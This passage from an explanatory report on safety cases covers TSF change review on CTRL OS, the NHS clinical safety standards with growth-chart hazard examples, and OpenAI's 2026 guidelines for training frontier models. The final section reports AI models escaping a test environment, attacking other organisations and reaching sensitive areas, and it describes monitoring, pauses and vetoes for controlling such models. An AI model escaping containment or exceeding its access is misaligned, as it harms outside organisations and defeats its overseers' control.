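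2. The automated checks run trudag, which finds that the file no longer matches the stored fingerprint and marks the claim "suspect", meaning that nobody has confirmed it since the change.
3. Another check, trudag-diff, runs the same test on the main version and shows only the warnings that are new in the merge request.
4. The engineer marks the claim as reviewed, even if someone else is the expert on it.
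5. A reviewer who knows TSF looks at the output of trudag-diff, sees that the change affects a claim with an expert's score, and asks that expert to look.
6. The expert rereads the claim and its evidence, and replies on GitLab, the service where the team discusses changes.

The team added trudag-diff because some evidence is in files outside the repository. Trudag fetches these files every time it runs, so two runs on the same code can give different warnings. Without trudag-diff, engineers would have to sort through warnings unrelated to their own work.

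In this example the expert should confirm the claim, because 20 milliseconds is still a limit. The case needs a separate claim that 20 milliseconds is short enough. Because trudag flags only the claims that cite a changed file, it can miss other claims that the change affects, and it will not flag this second claim unless the claim cites the configuration file.

### The score in the meantime

In Eclipse's *Trustable Compliance Report*, a suspect claim always scores zero. A link between two claims can become suspect too, if the text at either end changes. The child then adds nothing to its parent's score, however high its own score is. For the time limit, the scores would go like this:

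| Stage | Score in the proposed version | Score in the main version |
|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| After the edit | 0 | 0.9 |
| After the engineer marks the claim as reviewed | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| After the expert's review | The expert's new score | 0.9 until the merge |

The third row is a weakness because the expert's old score comes back as soon as the engineer marks the claim, even though the expert gave it to a different version of the file. If the reviewer in step 5 misses the change, the old score goes into the next release.

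Trudag has scored suspect claims as zero only since October 2025. Before that it left them out of the calculation, so a team could raise its score by breaking something. For example, a parent with two children that score 0.9 and 0.5 gets their mean, 0.7. If the weaker child became suspect, leaving it out would raise the parent's score to 0.9, while counting it as zero would lower the score to 0.45.

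A score can also fall just because an expert is unavailable to review a changed claim. The Eclipse Foundation allows the team to set that expert's score to zero, with a note explaining why. In the Foundation's sample file about the Sun, setting Neil's score to zero would lower the experts' mean from 0.7 to 0.3. If an expert has left for good, a reviewer may remove the old score, but the Foundation warns against using this to get rid of an inconvenient opinion.

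The Foundation also limits when a team may merge a change and leave a claim marked suspect. One acceptable reason is a bug in a validator script, because marking every claim that relies on the script as suspect stops its false scores from counting. An engineer may not mark a new claim suspect as a placeholder for evidence they can't find. Someone who corrects a spelling mistake may not leave the resulting suspect links for a colleague to clear.

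### What the reviews cost

Thursfield considers the shared repository the main reason to use TSF. The team publishes an up-to-date case with each monthly release, which he says is "still something of a stretch goal" in compliance work. Changes require experts to reread parts of the argument regularly. Their reviews also catch problems in the code, so the team rarely has to undo a bad change.

Reviews slow development, because an expert may be away and a change that touches many files can need many reviews. Thursfield says a one-line edit that only removes whitespace can require four reviewers. A fingerprint changes when any character does, so trudag treats a deleted space the same way as a deleted safety check. Thursfield advises flexibility. TSF lets a team merge first and review later, with a score of zero in the meantime, and he thinks this is sometimes the right choice.

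One remedy is to cite less of each file. *TSF process feedback, part 1* describes extensions that Thursfield's team wrote so that a claim can cite a single function, setting or heading. An edit elsewhere in the file then doesn't flag the claim for review. But a function can behave differently when another function it calls changes, and a narrow citation wouldn't flag that, so the team avoids some needless reviews at the risk of missing necessary ones.

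Reviewers also can't see which lines have changed in a file from outside the repository, only that the file has changed, because trudag doesn't keep the last known version. Nathan points this out in *TSF process feedback* and suggests recording the version that the team last reviewed, so that the tool can fetch it again and show the difference.

Storing text in a repository doesn't make anyone update it either. Thursfield finds that diagrams are especially likely to go out of date, because reviewers can't search them or compare versions line by line. His account is credible, since he volunteers the drawbacks of his own company's method. But he gives no figures for the hours spent on reviews or the number of faults they caught, so a manager couldn't use his account to judge whether the reviews are worth the time.

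### A size limit or modules

A larger argument takes more work to maintain. Thursfield says that the CTRL OS graph has become too big and has too many owners. He suggests aiming for 100 claims and perhaps enforcing a limit of 500. He thinks someone should be able to print out the argument and read it from start to finish, because otherwise nobody can be sure that it is free of contradictions.

Nathan thinks a fixed limit is arbitrary, because the right size depends on how much the argument covers and how finely the author divides it. He once turned every clause of an ISO standard into a claim, and the graph became unmanageably large. He got a better one by writing fewer claims that captured the intent of the standard. Derek Jones, who also questioned the scoring, objected that a limit would restrict what people could use TSF for, and said TSF needed modules instead.

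Nathan is building modular safety arguments. Each subsystem would have its own argument, with its own version number, and a project would import the arguments it needs, much as programmers import code libraries. An author could then keep each module short enough to read without limiting the length of the whole safety case.

Someone would still have to read across the modules. The Nimrod fire depended on both the refuelling valve and the hot-air duct, and a separate module for each could have been short, clear and correct without showing the danger. The team would also have to check one module's assumptions about another whenever either changed. The Eclipse Foundation wants authors to label some claims "public", so that other projects can rely on them and know that any change is a serious one. Its tools did not yet support the label at version 0.2.0, so it told projects to keep in touch instead.

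Kaspar Matas, TSF's project leader, adds in *TSF process feedback, part 4* that every claim, link, citation and validator needs maintenance, and that it is easy to add too many. He also doubts that the assurance case is always the best place for an alarm. An ordinary automated test could often catch the problem first, and the team could generate the case once the tests pass.

### Tracing a change to the claims it affects

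Many projects have no tool like trudag. *ACCESS* (2024) cites an earlier study which found that engineers mostly assess a change's effect on an assurance case by hand, sometimes with no record of which evidence supports which claim.

*Leveraging Artifact Trees to Evolve and Reuse Safety Cases* (2019), by Agrawal, Khoshmanesh and colleagues, presents a method meant to make that work easier. Safety Artifact Forest Analysis (SAFA) compares a new version of a system with the last approved one by following the recorded links between the items that developers produce, and draws the differences as a "Delta Tree". The researchers tested it on Dronology, a system that coordinates small drones, and found that it helped people identify changes that might affect safety. Someone still has to decide whether the safety claims remain true after those changes, and the study did not show that SAFA improves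 those decisions.

A follow-up, *Leveraging Traceability to Integrate Safety Analysis Artifacts into the Software Development Process* (2023), adds the reasons for each change. Safety staff want to know why the system changed, which risk the change reduces and how it could affect safety. They usually maintain the safety case, while developers produce the requirements and test results it depends on, so the people reading a change often didn't make it. On CTRL OS the developers do both jobs and can ask each other. But a fingerprint doesn't record why the code changed, and an engineer who joins two years later will need to know.

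*Developing and Maintaining the Assurance of Software with Open-Source Components*, by Karsai at Vanderbilt University, proposes recording a longer chain, from a requirement through the design, code and tests to the claim. Engineers can follow it forwards to see what a change affects, or backwards to see what a claim depends on. Karsai's example is an underwater vehicle that gets a new sonar to inspect pipelines. One claim about its safe return is that the software correctly estimates the remaining battery charge.

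The sonar could make that claim false by drawing more power, even though nobody had changed the battery software. Trudag would flag the claim only if the claim cited a file that had changed. Karsai's chain could lead from the sonar to the claim, but only if someone had recorded that the sonar uses the battery. These methods all depend on people recording the right links beforehand, so they can miss effects that nobody expected, which may be the most dangerous ones.

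### Changes outside the repository

A safety case can also become false when no file changes. *I came, I saw, I certified* (2024) repeats the general rule that a system's safety needs to be assured again when its operating context changes. But a customer who moves CTRL OS from a slow warehouse vehicle to a fast one makes no edit for trudag to detect. The Nimrod's safety case was also wrong about how the system was used, in its case about when crews used the hot-air duct, and a record of every change to the document would not have revealed the error.

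Data from products in use can also contradict a claim. A team can connect this data to the case, for example by having a validator query a database. On CTRL OS, a newly published security flaw can lead to a bug report and a lower score. If no such data is connected, the claim keeps its score whatever happens to the people using the product.

A safety performance indicator ties a claim to something that people can measure in operation, and sets a limit beyond which they must stop treating the claim as true. For the infusion pump, the claim would be that the pump never delivers more than the drug library allows. The indicator would be the largest volume delivered in any four hours, taken from the pump's log, and the limit would be 26.5 ml. The small overdose that Vašíček and colleagues found might have done no harm and produced no complaint, but anyone checking the log would have seen that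 the claim was false.

An indicator therefore gives a warning before an accident, which counting injuries can't do. It works only if the measurement is right. If the pump records a smaller volume than the patient receives, the recorded total could stay below the limit during an overdose.

Indicators are much better at refuting a claim than at confirming one. Suppose the claim is that a fault occurs less than once in 1,000 hours. If faults came at random and averaged exactly one per 1,000 hours, the chance of seeing none in *t* hours would be e^(−*t*/1000), which falls to 5 percent only after about 3,000 hours. A team that has seen no faults in the first 500 hours has learned little, because even at that rate the chance of seeing none would be about 61 percent. Ten faults in those 500 hours would be enough to reject the claim.

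The Eclipse Foundation recommends two practices that resemble safety performance indicators, although TSF has no feature by that name. The first is to measure how often the software fails to behave as promised, in testing and in production. The second is to monitor "advance warning indicators", conditions that tend to come before a failure. A developer could combine the two practices by writing a validator that returns zero when the field data cross a limit.

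Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues (2017), in *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases*, go further and let the software update its own case while it runs. One of their examples is an underwater vehicle with several sensors. In every 10 metres, it must take at least 20 sufficiently accurate measurements, and its sensors may use no more than 120 joules. If a sensor slows down or fails, the controller looks for a new speed and combination of sensors that meets both limits, checks it against a mathematical model, and adds the result to the assurance case as evidence. If it finds nothing suitable within two seconds, the vehicle stops. Their other example, a currency trading system, skips the trade when it can't find a suitable configuration.

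The two-second rule specifies in advance what happens when the software can't support the claim. Other indicators also need an agreed response, such as recalling a product or, under OpenAI's 2026 guidelines, pausing the training of an AI model. But Calinescu and colleagues assume that the requirements are correct. If 20 measurements were too few to find what the vehicle was looking for, it would keep producing new evidence that it had met a requirement that was set too low.

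### What exida assessed

Codethink hired exida, a certification company, to assess CTRL OS against IEC 61508, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems. Codethink wanted an assessment at safety integrity level (SIL) 3, the second strictest of the standard's four levels. Two assessors met with Codethink in August 2023, February 2024 and February 2025, and one of them, Moore, wrote *Results of the IEC 61508 Baseline Safety Case Functional Safety Assessment* (2025).

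The assessment covered four features of the operating system:

- scheduling critical processes in real time
- detecting a process that uses more than its allotted time
- detecting a process that misses its deadline
- terminating processes.

Moore concluded that Codethink's development process met the relevant requirements at SIL 3. He approved how the team reviews changes, tracks requirements and plans its tests. "Baseline" means exida judged the process and the planned work at a starting point. The assessors worked mainly from a snapshot of the documentation from 12 February 2025, and Moore considered the hardware and software version numbers "not relevant" at this stage. He said exida did not assess specific test results or scores. Codethink still had to complete the process and submit the operating system for a final assessment.

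The missing scores matter because Codethink uses them to decide whether it has tested enough. exida accepted that approach without judging the scores, so its report can't be used to answer the objections to averaging that TSF's users raised a year later.

The report also relies heavily on the review of changes. Because exida had assessed the modification process, versions of CTRL OS modified under it do not need a new assessment, and exida checks the process at periodic audits. This is sensible for a product released monthly, since nobody could repeat an assessment that often. But it makes the reviewer in step 5 more important, because an outside assessor may not see a missed change until the next audit, if at all.

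Codethink claimed more in its publicity than Moore had in the report. Its announcement, which exida published as *Codethink Announces World's First Baseline Safety Assessment for a Linux-Based OS* (2025), says that the assessment "validates Codethink's safety argument" for using CTRL OS in systems up to SIL 3 and ASIL D, the strictest level in the car industry's standard. Moore had approved a process and described what remained to be done, but a reader of the announcement could easily think that the operating system was ready for a car's brakes.

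### Ladkin's objection

Paul Sherwood, Codethink's chairman, invited members of a mailing list for safety specialists to comment on the report. Ladkin (2025), in *Baseline Safety Assessment for a Linux-based OS to SIL 3 /ASIL D*, congratulated Sherwood on the milestone but said he could not tell what the report claimed.

Ladkin explained that IEC 61508 assigns a SIL to a safety function, not to software. A safety function keeps the risk of some operation acceptable, for example by opening a valve before the pressure in a chemical reactor gets too high. The SIL sets how reliable that function must be, and the software that carries it out inherits a matching requirement. CTRL OS is general-purpose software, not tied to a reactor or any other machine, so it has no safety function from which to inherit a requirement. Ladkin read the report as stating that CTRL OS was suitable "for something"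 up to SIL 3, and asked Codethink to specify what that something was.

Sherwood replied the next day. As he understood it, exida's position was that CTRL OS "is a safety mechanism with very high diagnostic coverage", meaning that it detects a very large share of dangerous failures. He wasn't sure whether this fitted Ladkin's terms, and admitted that he still didn't fully understand the terminology of functional safety. He also pointed out that the car industry does certify software by itself, before anyone has chosen the vehicle.

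Sherwood's reply helps a little. A safety mechanism might detect missed deadlines and terminate processes, and these functions match the four features in Moore's report. But he didn't name an operation, a risk or a required failure rate, so he didn't answer Ladkin's question. In safety-case terms, the top claim lacked its context. A carmaker could supply that context, and give a reviewer a claim to test, by stating what the vehicle does when CTRL OS detects a missed deadline, how quickly it must respond, and what happens if the detection fails.

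Jones partly defended Codethink's report by saying that other exida assessments were just as impenetrable. Ladkin disagreed. The examples Jones had found were for devices such as flowmeters, and Ladkin thought each stated clearly which safety requirements the device was suitable for.

Thomas (2025), another member of the list, asked whether most of an assessment made for one safety function could be reused for another. This is the most important question for Codethink's customers, because reuse could save each of them from repeating most of the argument when they use a general-purpose operating system.

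### Whether a full assessment followed

In October 2025 Codethink announced another "positive and complete" assessment by exida, this time of the TSF method rather than CTRL OS. exida found that TSF met, and in many cases exceeded, the expectations in IEC 61508 for software development at SIL 3. It added that organisations following the reference model could be confident of meeting the requirements for a successful assessment. About six months later, TSF's developers were discussing whether the official definition of a link ran in the wrong direction. exida's approval is therefore weak evidence that an argument written with TSF will be logically sound.

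CTRL OS had not had a full assessment by March 2026. That month, Codethink released an early version of its mapping between TSF and IEC 61508 and said it would contribute the mapping to the Eclipse project once CTRL OS had passed.

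## Health software in England: developers required to write a safety case

Ladkin could not tell what CTRL OS was supposed to be safe for, and only a customer could have told him. English rules for health software handle this problem by requiring two kinds of safety case. Under the DCB0129 standard, the software's maker writes one about the product. Under its companion, DCB0160, each hospital or other care organisation that deploys the product writes another about its use there, so a product with 50 customers should have 51 safety cases.

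### What the law requires

The standards date from 2009. The Data Coordination Board's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018), the notice that issued the current version of DCB0129, cites section 250 of the Health and Social Care Act 2012 as its legal basis. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, written for a 2026 consultation, explains that this section only requires health and care bodies to "have regard to" the standards, which means taking them into account.

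Parliament has since provided for a stricter duty. One amendment, in force since July 2025, replaced "have regard to" with "must comply". Another, in force since February 2026, allows the duty to cover IT suppliers too. But NHS England says the old duty still applies to the 2018 versions, and that it will probably use the new powers when it revises them.

Other official guidance, NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*, is blunter and tells developers that DCB0129 is "legally required". The difference may not matter much to a small company, because its main customer is the National Health Service (NHS), and NHS organisations are not supposed to buy a product without a safety case from its maker.

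The revision has been slow. NHS England announced a review in December 2024, as Digital Health's *NHS England launches digital clinical safety standards review* (2024) reported. It held 11 focus groups in the first seven months of 2025, and all of them wanted the requirements to stay mandatory. Participants also asked for stricter rules for riskier products, more flexibility for the rest, and clearer consequences for organisations that ignore the standards. According to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, the public consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026. A report on the responses is due before any new version of the standards.

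### What a small company has to produce

A maker needs three main documents: a clinical risk management plan, then a hazard log, then a clinical safety case report. The plan sets out who will do the safety work, when, and how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable. The report summarises the argument and evidence that the product is safe. ISO 14971, the international standard for medical device risk, lets a maker keep its risk files to itself, but DCB0129 requires it to give the case report to the organisation deploying the product, according to the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971*.

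The Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health (RCPCH) publishes all three for its Digital Growth Charts. A hospital's record system sends a child's height or weight to the college's server. The server returns a centile, the percentage of comparable children who would measure less, and the record system plots it on a chart. The code is open source and is on GitHub with the safety documents.

The team records each hazard as a GitHub issue, the kind of page programmers use to report and discuss bugs. Labels show the hazard's severity and likelihood, and GitHub keeps the history of every change. RCPCH's *Digital Growth Charts Hazard Log* contrasts this with the NHS's spreadsheet template, in which anyone can delete a hazard by accident. The team may close a hazard that no longer applies but never deletes one. RCPCH's *Clinical Risk Management Plan* also makes safety a fixed item at the planning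 meeting the developers hold every two weeks.

Outsiders can add to a public log. One of the hazard entries began when John Meredith of Digital Health and Care Wales asked the team to clarify the units of measurement.

Marcus Baw, one of the lead developers, also wrote *SAFETY.md*, under the name pacharanero. It describes a general convention for keeping safety documents in a code repository. Under this convention, a small, low-risk tool needs only one file, while a regulated product has a separate file for each hazard and an automatic check that each file contains the required fields. Like the checks on BadgeApp's repository, this check can find an empty field but not a hazard that nobody has recorded.

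### One hazard, from cause to residual risk

Meredith's question led to the hazard "Wrong units of measurement". The cause is a mistake by a user or by the programmers who connect a hospital's system to the server. For example, if the system sent a height of 1.15 metres as "1.15" and the server works in centimetres, the server would calculate a centile for a child 1.15 centimetres tall. In the worst case, according to RCPCH, a clinician worried by one extreme result might order monitoring or treatment that the child doesn't need.

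RCPCH lists four controls:

- The server rejects values far outside the possible range. It refuses a height of 1.15 and returns an error message about metres and centimetres.
- The college provides a demonstration interface with similar checks, which other programmers can copy.
- Labels on the interface show the units, and an extreme result stands out from the child's earlier points on the chart.
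- Clinicians learn the correct units and learn not to act on a single odd measurement.

With these in place, the team rates the severity as minor and the likelihood as low. The residual risk is 1, the lowest on the five-level scale in DCB0129.

RCPCH can carry out only the first control entirely by itself, and that control works best on large errors. A weight in pounds is about 2.2 times the same weight in kilograms, so a 4 kg baby's weight given in pounds would be read as 8.8 kg. A check on the range of possible weights would accept this figure because it is normal for an older child. The other controls depend on the hospital's programmers and staff, so RCPCH leaves much of the remaining risk for the hospital to address in its own safety case.

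The ratings look less secure when all five hazards in the college's report are side by side:

| Hazard | Severity | Likelihood | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service is unavailable. | Minor | Low | 1 |
| A user or system enters wrong data. | Minor | Low | 1 |
| The data are in the wrong units. | Minor | Low | 1 |
| The service returns an incorrect centile. | Major | Very low | 2 |
| Another organisation runs its own faulty copy. | Minor | Medium | 2 |

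The last four can all lead to a clinician seeing a wrong centile, but only one is rated "major" for severity. The difference may be justified, because a single mistyped weight stands out from the child's other measurements, whereas a fault in the calculation could affect all of them. But a faulty copy of the software could also affect every measurement, and it is rated "minor". If the team rated it "major", the residual risk could rise above the two acceptable levels.

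A safety engineer would probably have recorded one hazard, the wrong centile, and listed the others as its causes. The team would then have had to judge the severity only once, or explain why it varied. The problem extends beyond this project. Sean White, who wrote the specification for DCB0129, observed in *A Structured Methodology for Systematically Describing Health Informatics Hazards* (2019) that the concept of a hazard is not well understood in this field.

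### The clinical safety officer

Every maker and deployer of health software must name a clinical safety officer. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* specifies a senior clinician with a current professional registration. A software company that has no such clinician can hire one. *The Clinical Safety Officer*, by Safehand, a consultancy in this field, adds that the officer signs off the documents but is not personally accountable for safety, because accountability stays with the organisation's top management.

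The officer can be closely involved in software development. At Concentric Health, whose web application records patients' consent to treatment, the officer approves every release and assesses every bug report and feature request. He also checks that each control works, and reviews the hazard log and the case report at least once a year, according to Concentric Health's *Clinical safety case report* (2025).

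The officer and other clinicians supply knowledge that few programmers have. The college's clinicians knew that children grow slowly, that doctors usually wait for several measurements before acting, and that a clinic can fall back on paper charts.

However, much of this knowledge went into explaining why harm was unlikely. Members of the project board said that in their long careers they had never seen severe harm caused solely by wrong growth chart data. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a doctor could see such harm without recognising its cause. Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, warn that staff may blame harm from software on some other part of a patient's care that is easier to investigate.

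Officers may also know little about safety engineering. Oskrochi and colleagues, writing from their own experience, say the usual training takes 9 to 12 hours, much of it online. An officer can tell the programmers what an overdose does to a patient, but after so little training probably can't build a thorough fault tree.

The clinical safety officer is not necessarily independent of the programmers either. RCPCH's plan requires whoever develops a safety argument to be independent of anyone who assures it. But Baw, the clinical safety officer, is also a lead developer. The case report says that the officer writes it, and Baw is also one of its named reviewers and its only named approver. The other named reviewer, the paediatrician Simon Chapman, is a lead developer too. Several managers also review the document, but they work for the organisation that makes the product. On another page about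 the growth charts, RCPCH says that they "do not rely on external validation", though anyone may inspect the code.

Combining the roles of developer and safety officer has advantages. Baw is a general practitioner who writes software, so he can trace a clinical hazard to the code without needing someone to explain the medicine or the software. Oskrochi and colleagues name a good understanding of the technology as one of three qualities that effective officers share. Another is the confidence to challenge senior people just before a release or a purchase, and an officer who wrote the code would also have to challenge his own work.

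Under certain NHS purchasing arrangements, described in NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, a national Clinical Safety Group reviews the maker's plan, hazard log and case report before it authorises a release. But nobody monitors compliance with the two standards centrally.

### What the maker has to leave to the hospital

On 23 July 2026 the college opened two investigations into results that KCHFT, an NHS trust in Kent, had seen in its patient record system, RiO. Neither problem was among the five hazards in the case report.

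The first concerned a chart for an eight-month-old girl with Down's syndrome who weighed 7.34 kg. The chart used the right curves for girls with the condition, and her weight appeared near the middle, but the label on the point put her at the 19th centile instead of the 49th. RCPCH's *Trisomy 21 Reference Mismatch Report* (2026) describes how the team repeated the calculation with two sets of reference data. The data for girls with Down's syndrome gave 49.37, and the data for girls in general gave 19.44, which rounds to the 19 on the label.

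The arithmetic was correct, but the curves and the label came from different references. Before launch, the team had tested the calculation on about 4,000 synthetic children and found that it agreed with earlier software to four decimal places, but those tests could not have caught this fault. The investigators still don't know whether it arose in RiO, in the software between the two systems, or in the college's own chart component. Nobody reported a wrong clinical decision, and the display later corrected itself.

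The second problem was not a malfunction at all. KCHFT enters every baby born at full term as born at exactly 40 weeks, to stay consistent with its paper charts. RCPCH's *Pooled Term Data Discrepancy Report* (2026) shows what this does to a girl born at 37 weeks and 2 days, weighing 2.79 kg:

| Babies used for comparison | Centile for birth weight |
|---|---|
| Born at 37 weeks and 2 days, as the college intended | 42 |
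| All babies born at full term, as on the paper chart | 11 |
| Born at exactly 40 weeks, as KCHFT entered her | 6 |

The trust's convention therefore gives a result that matches neither the college's method nor the paper chart. It also defeats one of the safeguards in the case report, which relies on clinicians noticing a point out of line with the others. The convention lowers every measurement in this girl's first month compared with the college's method, so no single point looks wrong.

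The nearest entry in the case report is "wrong data", but the causes listed there are all errors, and the trust had made a deliberate choice. To see the hazard, someone had to know both the convention, as the trust's staff did, and what the code would do with it, as the college's programmers did. The college is also partly to blame, since its code assumes 40 weeks when a hospital leaves out the length of pregnancy.

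More testing would not show which comparison is right, because each answers a different clinical question. The investigators referred the choice to the college's growth charts committee. They advised the trust to change nothing in the meantime, because switching would itself change some children's centiles. RCPCH's *Safety Investigations* links both problems to new entries in the hazard log.

Other hazards depend even more on the hospital. Concentric Health's list includes a consent form attached to the wrong patient's record. The company can design its screens to make this mistake less likely, but it doesn't control how staff check patients' identities. The *Investigation report* from HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, found that outpatient departments in different trusts identified patients in different ways and made little use of the unique NHS number. It also found no formal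 safety controls for patients with similar names. A residual risk that is acceptable in one hospital could therefore be too high in another.

Concentric Health lists 15 hazards and says that 10 to 12 of them, depending on how a hospital connects the software, need controls that only the hospital can put in place. It supplies a template for the hospital's own safety case, the *DCB0160 Clinical Safety Case Report addendum template*. According to the template, the hospital should keep its own hazard log, reassess each risk with its local controls, and get its own safety officer's approval before anyone uses the software with patients.

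The template saves a hospital a lot of work, but the company has already filled in some of the conclusions. These include its totals of six moderate and nine low risks, and a statement that all the hazards are acceptable or tolerable. A busy officer could add the hospital's name and sign a document that presents the supplier's judgement as the hospital's.

### How many systems have a safety case

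Oskrochi and colleagues made the first national count by sending freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in England in February and March 2025. They asked how many digital products each organisation used and how many of those products had safety cases. By June, 204 organisations had replied, and 178 of them gave a total number of products. Those 178 reported 14,747 deployments, counting a product once for every organisation that used it. Fewer organisations answered the questions about safety cases, so the percentages below have different bases and don't add up to exactly 100.

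| Safety cases held | Deployments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both maker's and deployer's | 1,612 of 9,292 | 17.3% |
| Maker's only | 746 of 8,560 | 8.7% |
| Deployer's only | 415 of 9,014 | 4.6% |
| Neither | 5,982 of 8,536 | 70.1% |

The researchers counted 5,982 deployments without documented assurance, shown in the last row. Their headline figure of more than 10,000 is an extrapolation to all 14,747 deployments. In the median organisation, about a quarter of products had both cases. Thirteen organisations reported both cases for every product they used, and the largest of these had 50 products.

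The organisations that replied also disagreed about what to count. The official definition covers any product that provides electronic information for health and social care, including some clerical systems, but one organisation counted only its "five core" record systems. Totals for hospital and community trusts ranged from 3 to 1,115. A trust that counted only its most important systems probably looked better than one that counted everything.

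The figures are better evidence of what hospitals have checked than of what makers have written, because a maker may have written a safety case that a hospital has no record of. One organisation admitted that it neither asked suppliers for the maker's case nor recorded it, although it thought suppliers should provide one by default. Anyone can read the growth chart report online, but a trust that had never filed a copy could have reported the charts as having no maker's case.

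They are even weaker evidence about harm, because Oskrochi and colleagues did not assess the quality of the cases or how dangerous each product could be. A booking system therefore counts the same as a prescribing system. The researchers also say that some existing cases are barely altered templates or were not updated after the software changed, so a product with both documents may still be unsafe.

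A council of clinical safety officers argued in 2024 that the risk from old systems was "likely lower" if they had run for years without trouble. People made the same argument about the Nimrod, and Oskrochi and colleagues answer it with cases from health care. An error in one supplier's version of a heart-risk calculator went undiscovered or uncorrected for seven years and affected at least 260,000 people. Problems in the national breast screening system lasted nine years and affected 122,000 women. These cases are good evidence that a system can appear to work normally for years despite a serious fault. But the researchers don't say whether those systems had safety cases, or whether writing one would have exposed the faults.

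In August 2026 the same four researchers warned that the government's plan to digitise the NHS "risks propagating patient harm at an unprecedented scale", as Healthcare in Europe's *“From bricks to clicks”?* (2026) reported. Their survey supports the part of the warning about missing safety checks, but it can't show how much harm will follow.

### AI tools that write clinical notes

Ambient voice technology drafts a clinical note from what is said in a consultation. These tools fit the standards' broad definition of health software, so the maker and the hospital should each write a safety case. But NHS England acknowledged in its 2026 consultation document that AI and ambient voice tools bring new kinds of risk that the current standards "do not adequately address". The focus groups had identified the same gap and also wanted stronger requirements for monitoring products after launch.

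Suppose a patient mentions a penicillin allergy and the tool leaves it out of the note. The obvious control is for the doctor to read the draft before saving it. As with the growth charts, the maker would be relying on the hospital, because only the hospital can give doctors enough time to read carefully at the end of a busy clinic.

The evidence would also have to be different. The college's investigators could explain the 19th centile because their code always gives the same answer for the same data. A language model may write two different notes from one recording, so a single successful test is weak evidence of how it will perform in the next consultation. The maker would need to measure how often the tool omits something important across many recordings, and repeat the measurement whenever the model changes. The hospital would have to check whether the rate is the same with its own patients'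 accents and in its noisy rooms.

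## OpenAI's 2026 guidelines: the training team writes the case

The maker of a note-taking tool can at least test one version of its model before a hospital uses it, but a model in training keeps changing. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt and is adjusted to score higher. By the end of a run, it may be able to do things that nobody tested at the start. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published guidelines under which the training team writes the argument that such a run is safe enough to start or continue.

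OpenAI doesn't claim to have full safety cases yet. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company calls them an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. It thinks developers should already have to produce "structured safety documentation" before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models). The company was still working on a framework to codify the practices.

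Bu Shuqing reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news article that covers the whole procedure, that OpenAI was already putting the recommendations into effect internally and expected to revise them in the following weeks. The recommendations include the written argument, a dissent report, vetoes for senior leaders and automatic pauses. "Putting into effect" is vague and could mean that OpenAI had drafted a form or that a leader had actually stopped a training run.

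OpenAI had recent reasons to publish the guidelines. Earlier in 2026 its models escaped from a test environment and attacked other organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. ITHome's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reported that, on the day it published the guidelines, OpenAI also announced that it had paused training of its latest model after a growing number of reports of AI agents gaining access to sensitive areas and behaving unexpectedly. The pause came before the guidelines, so it is poor evidence of how well the new procedure works.

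### From the first draft to the veto

The procedure has four steps:

1. The training team documents why the run is safe enough to start or continue.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate assessment of the risk.
3. The training team answers the dissent report.
4. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.

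The case has to cover how the team trains the model to behave as intended, contains it, and monitors it in real time.

Suppose a team wants to train a model for another month. It claims that its monitoring will catch every known kind of misbehaviour, and cites tests on last week's checkpoint, a saved copy of the model partway through training. The dissent author accepts the test results but points out that the model may behave differently after another month. This defeater challenges the inference from the test results to the claim. The team could answer by repeating the tests every three days and promising to stop if the results get worse. The leaders would then have to decide whether testing every three days is often enough.

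The dissent author's separate assessment of risk matters as much as the objections. If the dissent author only listed doubts, the team could answer them one at a time without anyone outside the team saying how much risk was left.

The dissent also comes later than in Hawkins's method for the infusion pump, where authors look for challenges after every level of the argument. OpenAI's dissent author starts when the document is complete, and by then the team may have booked the computers and promised a date.

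The senior leaders responsible for a run are accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and OpenAI wants this to count in their performance reviews. That gives them a reason to prevent incidents, but also a reason to avoid calling something an incident. Two other recommendations make it harder to avoid the label. During an investigation, staff should be able to request the raw records of a misaligned model's behaviour, and the company should keep unalterable records of what its models do.

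Internal oversight bodies, such as the board's Safety and Security Committee, should have access to the safety case. Auditors should have enough access to check whether its argument is valid. The Nimrod's independent adviser used less access than this.

### When a new finding undermines the case

If a new finding, such as a security flaw, invalidates the case, OpenAI should immediately activate a plan to pause every affected run. This response is stronger than the one on CTRL OS, where a doubtful claim scores zero but the team can still merge the change and review it later.

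OpenAI also wants a run to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. This is a sensible default, because training stops if an alert arrives while everyone is asleep. But a tired engineer could keep a run going by acknowledging an alert without dealing with it, much as an engineer on CTRL OS can restore a claim's old score by marking the claim as reviewed.

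Developers use models to generate training data and to score other models, so a misaligned model can affect its successors, and a pause doesn't undo those effects. ITHome reports that OpenAI wants its teams to be able to trace all such uses and remove the effects. A safety case for a later model would include this history as part of its context.

OpenAI says that after a serious incident, researchers should look for the root cause and give colleagues regular updates. It also says the company should tell affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish the findings when the investigation ends. Outsiders could then compare what went wrong with what the safety case had claimed, if they could also see the case.

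### Continuing training and releasing a model

OpenAI has a separate process for releases. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, commits the company to documenting why a model's risks are acceptable and listing foreseeable conditions under which that justification "may no longer hold". The risks include any that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage in a single incident. If the residual risk is too high, OpenAI won't deploy the model without further safety measures.

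This is close to a safety case, though OpenAI doesn't use the name there. It differs from a case for continuing training in several ways:

| | Continuing training | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Example of a top claim | It is acceptably safe to train this model for two more weeks on our own computers. | This version is acceptably safe for public use with these safeguards. |
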